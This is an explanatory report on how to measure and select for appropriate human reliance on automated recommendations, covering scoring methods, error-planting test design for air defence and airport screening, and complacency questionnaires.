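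Berger and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, from dermatologists to online crowd workers. People adopted right advice that contradicted their first judgement only 34% of the time, but kept a correct judgement against wrong advice 80% of the time. The researchers concluded that people were poor at telling good advice from bad and also took too little advice overall, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Because the systems were right in 77% of cases, sticking to a first judgement caused more errors than it prevented.

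Their pooled rates imply a d′ of about 0.4, which isn't comparable with B's 2.4 because it comes only from cases of disagreement, which are the hard ones. B's d′ drops to 1.4 when calculated from her 21 disagreements alone.

Schoeffer and colleagues defend tests that show the advice without first asking for an unaided decision. In many jobs the advice is on the screen from the start, so nobody judges the case independently beforehand. People may also become slower to give up an answer once they have committed to it, so asking for a first answer could have caused some of the stubbornness in the ten datasets. A test that starts with an unaided classification would measure a different job from that of a Patriot crew with ten seconds to decide. An assessor could use a realistic session to score acceptance and rejection, and a slower one, with the advice held back at first, to find out why an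 operator let errors through.

Researchers have not agreed on how to score this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, published between 2020 and 2025, that claimed to measure appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. Sixteen reported accuracy, thirteen over-reliance, and only eight under-reliance. Ten used RAIR, nine RSR, eight the agreement rate and eight the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the switch fraction as how often people adopt advice they initially disagree with. B's is 8 out of 21, or 38%. Neither the switch fraction nor the agreement rate takes into account whether the advice was right.

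The review sorts the definitions into three groups. Ten of the experiments only compared the final decision with the advice. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues. Two used a method by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, which expresses the system's good and bad influence as odds ratios.

These choices can reverse the conclusion about an operator. If over-reliance is the share of wrong advice accepted and under-reliance is the share of right advice rejected, B's over-reliance is 2 out of 10, or 20%, and her under-reliance is 5 out of 90, or 6%. The appendix to the review defines over-reliance as the number of correct first decisions that the advice turned into mistakes, divided by the number of initial disagreements. It defines under-reliance as the number of wrong final decisions made despite right advice, divided by the same total. B's over-reliance is then 1 out of 21, or 5%, and her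 under-reliance is 5 out of 21, or 24%, so she appears to trust the machine too little rather than too much. An employer who quotes either figure should print the formula next to it.

Published results are also a weak basis for setting standards for trained crews. The participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22 experiments, and the researchers simulated the AI in seven. Most of the experiments covered a single session, so they could not show how reliance changes as people get to know a system. Raees and Papangelis still make a good case for scoring behaviour rather than using trust questionnaires, since people can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

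### When an operator should override

So far every mistake has counted the same, which is rarely true at work. Let p be the probability, given everything the operator knows, that a recommendation is wrong. If she accepts it, the expected cost is p times the cost of a wrong acceptance. If she overrides it, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong override. Overriding is the better choice when

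(1 − p) × cost of a wrong override < p × cost of a wrong acceptance

which rearranges to

p > cost of a wrong override ÷ (cost of a wrong override + cost of a wrong acceptance)

Suppose software recommends that a baggage screener clear a bag. Score the harm of a needless search as 1 and the harm of letting a weapon through as, say, 20, though the true ratio is surely larger. She should then have the bag searched whenever the chance that the advice is wrong exceeds 1/21, or just under 5%, even if the advice is probably right.

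The probability p depends on the system's record and on what the operator finds when she looks. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) states that a person's best threshold shifts with what the system has indicated, because its output is evidence. Suppose that 10% of recommendations are wrong, and that a quick check turns up a discrepancy in 60% of wrong cases and 5% of right ones. Before checking, p is 10%, which is already above the screener's threshold, so without the check she ought to refuse everything the software recommends. If the check finds a discrepancy, p rises to 57%. If it finds nothing, p falls to 4.5% and she can clear the bag.

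In missile defence, by contrast, a wrong override may do more harm than a wrong acceptance. Suppose the software reports a ballistic missile heading for an occupied base. If the crew wrongly overrides it, the warhead reaches the base, whereas wrongly accepting it may only waste an interceptor. If a wrong override is treated as 20 times as bad as a wrong acceptance, the threshold becomes 20/21, or about 95%. If a discrepancy raised p to 57%, the baggage screener should search the bag, but the missile crew should still fire.

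Whether it is worse to wrongly accept a recommendation or wrongly reject it depends on who else is in the sky. The loss of the F/A-18 showed that accepting a false ballistic-missile report can kill someone. When the label is "hostile aircraft" and many friendly flights are nearby, a wrong acceptance may well be the worse mistake. A single threshold for the whole job would therefore be wrong for some recommendations. The organisation has to decide how serious each mistake is for each kind of recommendation and tell the operator before the test, because she can't work this out when she has only seconds to decide.

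The costs also change the ranking of the three operators.

| Cost of a wrong override | Cost of a wrong acceptance | A's total | B's total | C's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 45 | 60 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 102 | 801 |

C's suspicion brings her close to B when wrong acceptances are much worse than wrong overrides, and she would overtake B if they were more than 35 times as bad. A does best when wrong overrides are the more serious error, even though she has checked nothing. B beats A only if a wrong override is less than 1.6 times as bad as a wrong acceptance.

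It does not follow that A is the right person for missile defence. B behaved the same way under every set of costs in the table, whereas a competent operator who knew the costs would move her threshold. Signal detection theory gives the best place for it:

c = ln(β) ÷ d′, where β = (number of right recommendations ÷ number of wrong ones) × (cost of a wrong override ÷ cost of a wrong acceptance)

With the screener's costs, an operator with B's sensitivity should override about 17 right recommendations and 9 wrong ones, for a total cost of about 29 instead of 45. An assessor who saw only that she rejected more good advice than bad would probably fail her. With the costs reversed, she should override fewer than two of the ten errors, for a total of about 9, only slightly below A's 10. In that job, even a sensitive operator can contribute little by overriding, and better checks would help more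 than a more sceptical crew.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) score reliance in a similar way in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker facing the same task, and separate the loss from following the advice too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell cases apart. In a rough version for B, using the screener's penalties for each kind of error, 16 of her 45 points would come from a badly placed threshold and 29 from limited sensitivity. A clear instruction about those penalties might move a threshold in an afternoon, but sensitivity depends on knowing what to check and having the means to check it.

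None of these scores gives credit for a check that ends in acceptance. An operator who repeats the IFF query, gets a friendly reply and accepts the label "friend" has challenged the system, but the table of outcomes doesn't distinguish her from A. A check can also take more time than it is worth. With a 10% chance of error and the screener's costs, even a perfect check is worth no more than 0.9, the expected cost of searching the bag without checking first. With the costs reversed, it is worth no more than 0.1, and the loss from a crew's ten-second delay may be greater than that. Assessors need to log checks and their timing separately from the final decision.

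### How much ten planted errors can show

B caught 8 of 10 planted errors, but her average over a long series of such tests might be quite different. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion from a small sample, gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 94%, so she might miss half the errors or only one in sixteen. The exact binomial method, which is more cautious, gives 44% to 97%.

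This makes a pass mark unreliable for judging one person. Suppose the organisation wants operators who catch at least 80% of errors and passes anyone who catches eight out of ten. An operator whose true rate is exactly 80% would fail about one time in three, and one whose true rate is 60% would pass about one time in six. Even an operator who catches all ten may have a true rate below 80%, because the interval for that score extends down to 72%.

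This makes d′ uncertain too. On the usual large-sample approximation, its 95% interval is about 1.4 to 3.4 for B and 0.3 to 2.5 for C, and the difference between them could easily be chance (p is about 0.18). B and C are much easier to tell apart by how often they wrongly reject good advice, because the test contained 90 correct recommendations. The interval for that rate is about 2% to 12% for B and 35% to 55% for C. A test with few planted errors will therefore detect needless overriding much sooner than a difference in the ability to catch mistakes.

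Participants' accuracy scores in Mishra and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, about what luck alone would have produced over 16 cars if all 240 people had been equally good (12 points). The researchers' statistical model also estimated the lasting difference between participants at practically zero. Hiring the top tenth on these scores would therefore have meant selecting people for luck. Trained operators probably differ in skill more than members of the public do when judging used cars. Even in this study, people who knew more about cars were somewhat more likely to reject wrong advice, a difference that the overall score did not show.

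More planted errors narrow the range, but slowly. With 48 caught out of 60, the interval is about 68% to 88%. To show with 95% confidence that an operator catches at least nine errors in ten, an assessor would need to see her catch 29 in a row. If only one recommendation in ten is wrong, 60 errors require 600 recommendations. Raising the error rate shortens the test, but an operator who notices will sensibly lower her threshold for challenging recommendations, and her score will be a weaker guide to how she behaves when errors are rare. Planting the same fault 60 times would add little, because an operator who spots the first will spot the rest.

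Ten planted errors are still enough to identify Operator A. The interval for catching none out of ten is 0% to 28%, well below any standard an employer might set. For operators with middling scores, the assessor can plant new errors over several sessions and pool the results. The assessor has to fix the number of sessions beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good enough will pass too many people who were just lucky.

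## Building test scenarios that contain wrong advice

An assessor who plants errors in a session has to decide when each one appears, how convincing it looks and how the candidate could expose it. A candidate might catch eight out of ten errors in a quiet session with an obvious one every few minutes, but miss the only error in a long, busy session. Her score depends on the scenario as well as her ability, so an employer can compare two candidates only if their scenarios were equally hard.

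### Answering before the advice appears

If candidates classify each track before the software's label appears, the assessor learns what they would have decided alone. People who are unsure still give way to the software's advice after making their own choice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used simulated drone strikes to test 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight pictures of possible targets for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then gave an opinion, which was in fact random, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

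When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1% for first answers to 53.8% for final answers after a disagreement. Online, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

If first answers were as accurate in those trials as in the rest, the laboratory figures imply that participants gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they had been right. The online averages imply that people gave up right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, although in the researchers' statistical model the opposite was true, as in the laboratory.

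Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that people might have noticed something wrong with a robot that disagreed half the time. That would have been hard, because a robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with the laboratory participants in about eight trials out of twelve instead of six. Nobody received feedback, and the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Following a partner you believe to be better is reasonable when you are close to guessing. In the laboratory, those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it than those who switched (66% against 49%).

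The experiments show how readily uncertain people defer to a machine, but they provide little evidence of whether people check its advice, because participants had nothing to check. Deference also depends on the type of question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality at all.

For an air-defence test, it seems better to show the label from the start, as the real console does, and to find out afterwards what the candidate can do without it.

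### Evidence that can refute the advice

A planted error is a fair test only if the candidate could have detected it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick met this condition in the experiments that established the study of automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes one with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle, watched gauges for readings in the red, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what to do.

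The eight flights, each about eight minutes long, contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction at another six. Participants knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 people in the analysis followed all six, and one followed none.

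Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated such results as a warning about modern cockpits in general. The totals are less alarming because the aid was right 88 times out of 100.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

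The bottom row comes from Skitka's overall averages, and the 6.0 is what remains after subtracting the rows above it. With the aid, people gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five, though people would probably have changed their behaviour before then.

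The comparison may exaggerate the harm. Any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, whereas an ordinary event required the correct response. Some wrong instructions concerned a gauge that was not in the red, so a person without the aid could be right by doing nothing. Skitka's figure of 65% accuracy for the aided group on unannounced events is too high, since missing 2.44 out of six leaves 59%.

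Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through simulated flights with automation failures. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to cross-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only afterwards, and pilots who had just flown well may have been readier to say they felt accountable. Skitka mentions a companion study in which two-pilot crews also made these errors, although it had no lone pilots for comparison.

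Later reviewers have accepted that these errors occur but have debated their causes. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that both novices and experts make them and that neither training nor instructions prevent them. They attributed the errors in large part to how people divide their attention. Alberdi et al. (2009) objected to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause, and so a single remedy such as more training, when several mechanisms can produce the same error.

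A candidate who accepts wrong advice may never have looked at the altitude reading that contradicts it, or may have seen the reading and deferred to the advice anyway. To distinguish the two, the designer can hide the reading until the candidate opens it, and log whether she does. If the reading is always visible on the real console, however, this makes checking harder in the test than at work. An eye tracker avoids that problem, but it cannot show whether she understood what she looked at.

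Asking a candidate what she saw is unreliable. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that never appeared. A candidate might sincerely report seeing the altitude fall when the log shows it rising.

### How often the system is wrong

If the real software misclassifies one track in 200, more than half of 120-track sessions will contain no errors, and collecting 60 errors would take about 12,000 tracks. Planting errors more often makes the test practical, but it also makes candidates more suspicious than they would be at work.

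A visual search experiment shows how much the rate can matter. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A test with tools in half the pictures would therefore have put the same people's miss rate at about a quarter of what it was when tools were rarest.

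In a follow-up study, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that people missed more targets when targets were rare because their threshold for reporting one shifted, while their sensitivity stayed much the same. If that also held for judging automated advice, a test with frequent errors could measure whether an operator can tell good advice from bad, but it would misrepresent how readily she overrides advice at work.

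This may not hold for an operator who trusts her software, because she may stop looking, whereas these people had to inspect every picture. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a tracking task, a fuel-management task and an automated engine monitor to supervise. People whose monitor was equally reliable throughout caught about a third of its failures, while those whose monitor alternated between more and less reliable periods caught about 82%. So operators will be more alert in a test where the software visibly varies in quality than when they use a system that performs steadily for months.

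A planted error is most realistic when it is the first after a long period without errors. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, planted one failure in a half-hour session. People with several tasks noticed it less often than people who only had to monitor, and less often when it came late in the session than early. Half an hour is much shorter than the months of correct labels that a missile crew may see.

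Each operator can be tested on a first failure only once. Operators who have caught the system in an error treat it differently afterwards, and one bad experience seems to change people's checking more than a run of good ones does. An operator who noticed the first planted error has therefore already been warned when she meets the second. One result per person is far too little to judge an individual, but the results are more informative across a workforce. If 30 of 60 operators missed their first failure, the 95% interval for the whole group's miss rate would be about 38% to 62%.

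The designer can compromise by starting with a long stretch in which the advice is correct except for one late error, then running a stretch with more frequent errors. The first stretch shows how the workforce responds to a rare failure, and the second provides most of the evidence about each individual. Combining the scores would hide the difference between responses to rare and frequent errors.

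### Plausible errors and missing alerts

Wrong advice that is too obvious, such as labeling an airliner cruising at 450 knots a "ballistic missile", tests little more than whether the candidate is paying attention. But if the advice matches a mistake people would make anyway, the test can't show whether they relied on the machine.

Shaw and Nave (2026) ran into this second problem. Their Wharton School preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reports three experiments using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. In the first, 238 people could consult a chatbot and 121 could not. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, with equal confidence.

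People consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting an answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". But people without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. The drop from that baseline to 31.5% accuracy on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong is a better measure of the harm. Where it was right, accuracy rose to 71.0%.

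A planted error in air defence should look ordinary until the operator checks a specific piece of evidence, such as a second IFF reply or another unit's radar. The designer should first try the scenario on trained operators who can't see the software's label. If most of them can't identify the track, the scenario doesn't test reliance on the software. Skitka's unaided group provided this check for the unannounced events, noticing 97% of them.

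The session also needs correct advice that looks suspicious. For example, the system may correctly identify an aircraft as friendly although its transponder is broken, or as hostile although it is flying along a civil route. If the advice is wrong in every unusual case, a candidate can score well by rejecting it whenever something looks odd, and she will take that habit back to a job where most oddities have an innocent explanation.

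The session should include missing alerts because noticing an unflagged threat and rejecting a wrong label appear to be partly different skills. An operator who checks every label may still never look at an unlabelled part of the screen. In a second experiment with 144 students, working alone or in pairs, Skitka found that participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events but followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Explaining both kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions participants followed, but not the number of events they missed.

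Scenarios in which the system misses a threat are harder to score because the candidate has no recommendation to reject. The designer has to decide in advance when the threat becomes visible, how long the candidate has to report it and what counts as reporting. Without those limits, an assessor could give credit to someone who mentions an aircraft only after it has reached the base.

### Workload, deadlines and rank

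Workload affects omissions in particular. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the tracking and fuel tasks, people caught nearly all the engine monitor's failures. A candidate who only checks labels therefore has a much easier task than a crew member who also handles the radio and watches other tracks. But if the assessor keeps adding tasks until everybody fails, the results can't show who is better.

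In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a time limit made people less accurate but did not increase how often they followed wrong advice. The experiment gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 people as long as they liked. With the chatbot available, accuracy was 38.9% under the limit and 51.9% without the limit. On a single puzzle that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, the limit reduced accuracy by about the same amount, from 46.9% to 32.6%. Those who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 72.3% of the time under the limit and 74.6% without the limit. The limit had a larger effect on how often people followed correct answers, reducing it from 80.3% to 67.4%, but it had no statistically significant effect on how well they distinguished correct answers from wrong ones (p = 0.102).

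In a pooled analysis of all three experiments, time pressure did increase surrender. When people consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer to a puzzle, the time limit roughly tripled the odds that they followed that answer instead of replacing it with the right one. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval of 1.03 to 9.88.

With the deadline, the share of those cases in which people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%. The share in which they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. The share in which they followed it rose by only about 4 points. The deadline mostly seems to have stopped people from working out a better answer. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may explain some of the cases in which people rejected the wrong answer but still failed.

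Puzzles are very different from air defence, and the participants were not trained operators. Still, an assessor who shortens a deadline and sees more mistakes should not assume that the candidates have become more obedient. The assessor could sensibly time trained operators on each check before setting the deadline. If the slowest useful check takes 20 seconds, a candidate with 45 seconds can choose whether to check, but one with ten seconds can only accept the label or guess. Some correct warnings should still leave no time for a check, because an operator who insists on checking every missile will sometimes act too late.

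A superior's endorsement also complicates the test. A battalion officer who agrees with the label may have seen another radar, so the candidate would be sensible to give his opinion some weight. The briefing should therefore state whether the officer has any information of his own. He should also endorse right and wrong labels equally often, or candidates will learn that his endorsement indicates a wrong label. Whether a candidate contradicts him depends partly on crew communication, which needs its own exercise, so he should endorse labels on only a few tracks, and these should be scored separately.

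### What the candidate knows beforehand

Telling candidates that the software can be wrong does not seem to spoil a test. Skitka's participants knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. At the end of the first experiment, they even underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

A more detailed warning changes behaviour. In the second experiment, Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. A third group was told about the two kinds of error people make with automation and how to avoid them. On average, the groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, and only the third group's improvement was statistically reliable. Half of all the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, which made no difference. An assessor who lectures only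 one of two candidates on automation bias before the session is therefore giving them different tests.

Feedback during the session changes behaviour even more. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. This effect is useful in training, but in an assessment it changes the behaviour being measured, so candidates should not get their results until the debrief.

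Hiding the existence of planted errors from candidates is harder to justify than hiding their timing. Assessors can tell candidates that the session may contain simulated faults without saying how many there are or when they will occur. Candidates also need to know how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Fictional threats in real baggage

Airports already test staff with planted events during ordinary work. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, she sees a message that it was fictional and can then examine the original image. If she clears the bag or runs out of time, she sees a message that she missed the threat. The machine records the result, and her detection score is the share of projected threats that she reported.

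Adding fictional threats during routine screening solves part of the problem of rare errors, because the daily tests accumulate. Suppose the software adds a threat to one bag in 50 and a screener inspects 2,000 bags a week. After four weeks she has seen 160 fictional threats, and if she reported 80% of them, the 95% interval for her detection rate is about 73% to 85%. These tests take place during her normal work, with real passengers and queues.

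In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger studied when such scores are good enough to judge one person. They recommended combining data over a long enough period, using a large library of threats that represents what screeners need to find, and taking account of image difficulty. A gun seen from the side in a nearly empty bag is much easier to find than the same gun seen end-on beneath a laptop, so a screener can score badly because she happened to be shown hard images.

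Managers can also use the method to study working conditions. European rules require screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes. In *Time on Task and Task Load in Visual Inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) spent four months comparing 22 airport screeners who worked for up to an hour at a time with 19 who stopped after 20 minutes. Detection held steady at low and average workloads. When the workload was high, the screeners inspected images faster and detected fewer threats as the hour went on. Individual scores that ignore workload would therefore penalise screeners who work on the busiest lanes.

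Unnecessary alarms are harder to score than misses. When a screener reports a threat in a bag with no projected image, the machine can show her that it was not a test, but it can't determine whether the bag is harmless, and it may contain a real knife. The airport has to combine the machine's record with the result of the bag search to tell whether she is vigilant or too suspicious.

The immediate feedback also trains screeners while the system assesses them. Their scores may rise because they have become better at finding threats, or because they have come to recognise the images in the library. Projection also makes screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would. This may help them stay alert, but it means that their scores measure how well they perform with projection switched on.

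Ordinary projection tests whether a person can find an object, not whether she can reject a machine's advice about it. To test reliance on software that draws a box around suspicious items, the airport would have to project a threat without the box, so that the alert is missing, or draw a box around something harmless. A box around a harmless item is a wrong recommendation, and it leads to a needless search unless a message prevents it.

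### Planting errors in live work

Projection is fairly safe because a bag can wait. When the screener raises the alarm, the software should display a message that the threat was a test before anyone calls the police, and the real image is still there to inspect. In April 2006, officials evacuated a security area at Atlanta's airport for about two hours because of a test image. The head of the US Transportation Security Administration said that the software had failed to display the message. The agency had also switched projection off after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because it feared delays and panic if screeners took the images for real threats, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2004).

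A live missile battery can't rely on such a message. When Patriot launched at a false track in 2003, the interceptor hit a real F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The same could happen if an assessor planted a false track to see whether the crew would question it. Labelling a real hostile aircraft as a friend is also dangerous, because a candidate who believes the label will let the attack through. Software could in principle block the launch whenever a track is fictional, but the block might also delay a shot at a real missile that arrived during the test.

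In a nuclear control room, a false alarm could lead an operator to shut down a healthy reactor, and a withheld alarm could let a real fault develop. Even when staff respond correctly to a fictional problem, they have less attention for a real one. An inserted event may also reach people who don't know about the test, such as a neighbouring battery or a maintenance team, and they may act on it.

Inserting a test event into live work is defensible where the organisation can remove the event before anyone takes an action that is hard to undo, and where it cannot hide a real event or delay the response to one. Inspecting recorded X-rays or reviewing old intelligence files would often meet both conditions, but air defence on alert would not. An air defence battery can get much of the realism from a separate console that receives recorded traffic and has no connection to the launchers or to other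 units. Candidates will know that they are taking a test, but failing it will not cause any deaths.

### An illustrative air-defence session

The example specification below describes one session on an isolated simulator for an operator who decides whether to approve engagements in semi-automatic mode. Nobody has validated it, and a unit would need to adjust the numbers to its own equipment and rules.

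The session contains 120 tracks in two 75-minute halves, with a break between them. The candidate also answers routine radio calls. Software labels 117 of the tracks and recommends engaging or holding fire, and 110 of those recommendations are right. The first half contains one planted error, after about 55 tracks, and the second half contains the other nine.

| Planted error | Number | Evidence against it |
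|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft labelled an anti-radiation missile | 2 | Speed and altitude fit an aircraft; a second IFF query gets a friendly reply |
| Friendly aircraft labelled a hostile aircraft | 2 | It is following a route in the airspace order; a second IFF query gets a friendly reply |
| False ballistic-missile track | 2 | A neighbouring unit's radar shows nothing there |
| Hostile aircraft labelled a friend | 1 | It has left its route and turned towards the base; it does not answer a second IFF query |
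| Hostile aircraft with no label or alert | 3 | The display shows it turning towards the base and descending |

For each of these, the candidate has at least 45 seconds to act, and the slowest useful check takes 20 seconds. Twelve of the correct recommendations look suspicious, for instance because a friendly aircraft's transponder is broken. Another five are warnings of real ballistic missiles that leave only 15 seconds to act, so a candidate who checks everything will respond to some of them too late. A scripted battalion officer, who has no information beyond the label, endorses two of the seven wrong labels and 31 of the 110 correct ones, about 28% of each.

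Before the session, the candidate practises on the console until she can carry out every check. In the briefing, she learns that the software is usually right, that the session may include faults, what the officer can see, and how the unit ranks the harm from each kind of mistake. She does not learn how many faults there will be or when they will occur.

For every track, the simulator records when the label appeared, which readouts she opened, whom she asked and what they answered, what she said aloud, and what she finally did and when. The report then gives separate results for:

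- ordinary right recommendations, suspicious-looking right ones and urgent missile warnings
- wrong labels rejected, and whether she replaced each with the right decision
- missing alerts noticed in time
- the single error in the first half
- checks made, including those that ended in acceptance

After another break, the operator works through the ten planted situations again, in a different order and with different directions of approach, but without labels or a deadline. If she correctly identifies a track whose wrong label she accepted earlier, the assessor may be able to tell from the log whether she had failed to look, run short of time, or seen the evidence and deferred to the label. If she still gets it wrong, her difficulty is probably with identifying aircraft rather than with the software. She may recognise some of the situations, so a success is weaker evidence than a failure.

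One such session should not decide a candidate's career, because rejecting five of the seven wrong labels gives a 95% interval of about 36% to 92% for the true rejection rate. Rejecting 20 of 28 over four sessions with fresh scenarios would narrow the interval to about 53% to 85%, though only the first session can contain a first failure. The unit should also retire each scenario before candidates start sharing its details.

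In the debrief, the assessor first asks how many recommendations the candidate thought were wrong and why she challenged or accepted each one, and writes down the answers before revealing anything. In Skitka's first experiment, people who gave higher estimates of the number of wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (r = −0.44), so a candidate who missed seven errors and reports none probably didn't notice them. The assessor then replays the tracks alongside the log, because the candidate's memory of what she saw may be wrong, and goes through the good advice she rejected as well as the bad advice she took. The candidate should leave knowing which faults the real software is known to have and which ones the designer invented, or she may go back on duty distrusting it for faults it doesn't have.

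## Selecting people: questionnaires, aptitude tests and their limits

A session with planted errors occupies a simulator for hours, and the candidate must already know the console. An air force with thousands of applicants would like to identify earlier and more cheaply those who are likely to check the software rather than just agree with it. A questionnaire takes five minutes and a memory test perhaps half an hour, but their usefulness depends on how well the scores predict people's later responses to wrong advice.

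### How employers validate a selection test

To validate a test, an employer gives it to applicants, later measures how well those hired do the job, and calculates the correlation between score and performance. The correlation, r, is 0 when performance neither rises nor falls with the score, and 1 or −1 when the score predicts performance perfectly. Its square is the share of the variation in performance that the score accounts for, so a test with an r of 0.3 accounts for 9%.

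The performance measure used to validate a selection test matters as much as the test itself. If the Army had validated questionnaires against the Patriot certificate, it might have chosen one that favoured soldiers who engage quickly and question nothing. An employer who wants operators to rely on automation appropriately has to validate the test against a measure of appropriate reliance.

Measurements of how often an operator catches wrong recommendations are noisy. Suppose operators catch 70% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people. If the assessor plants only ten wrong recommendations per person, luck accounts for nearly half of the variation in measured catch rates. A questionnaire that correlates 0.30 with people's true catch rates would then correlate only about 0.22 with the measured ones.

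Employers also distort the result because they can follow up only the people they hired. Suppose a test correlates 0.40 with later performance among all applicants, and the employer hires the top 30%. The scores of those hired have a standard deviation only about half that of the applicants' scores, so there is much less difference in score left to go with differences in performance. Among these people the correlation drops to about 0.22. Psychologists call this range restriction and correct for it with a formula:

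R = rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among those hired, and U is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the hired applicants' scores. In the example U is 1.94, and the formula turns 0.22 back into 0.40. It assumes that performance rises linearly with the score, with equal scatter at every score, and that the employer chose people on this score alone. If interviewers also favoured applicants who seemed confident, the corrected figure may be wrong.

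### Complacency, trust and perfect machines

Most of the questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements about machines, usually on a five-point scale.

| Questionnaire | A typical statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Complacency-Potential Rating Scale (1993) | Automatic landing systems have made flying safer |
| 2019 revision, workload part | When I am busy, I should hand a task to automation |
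| 2019 revision, monitoring part | Watching an automated system all the time is wasted effort |
| Propensity to trust machines | I trust a machine until it gives me a reason to stop |
| Perfect automation schema, high expectations | Automated systems always decide correctly |
| Perfect automation schema, all-or-none thinking | An automated system that makes a mistake is broken |

Small studies have compared scores on the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale with actual monitoring performance. In *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh et al., 1993), 24 people who were not pilots tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to spot any it missed. Among people with high complacency scores, the only group for which the paper reports this correlation, those with higher scores detected fewer of the missed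 malfunctions (r = −0.42). If this group was half of the sample, the 95% interval would run from about −0.80 to +0.20, so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

*Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the MITRE Corporation (Gawron, 2019), describes an experiment with 40 undergraduates in which the group with high complacency scores monitored automation less well. Complacency scores also correlated 0.71 with a measure of cognitive failures (everyday lapses of attention and memory) and 0.60 with proneness to boredom. The scale may therefore predict poor monitoring partly because absent-minded people score high on it. If so, an employer could measure absent-mindedness directly.

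The scale is out of date. Some of its items are about video recorders and library card catalogues. When researchers gave 12 of its 16 items to 475 people online for the 2019 revision, the items no longer grouped as they had in 1993. Three of the four sub-scores had internal consistencies below 0.4. Internal consistency measures how closely the items in a score correlate, and test designers usually want at least 0.7.

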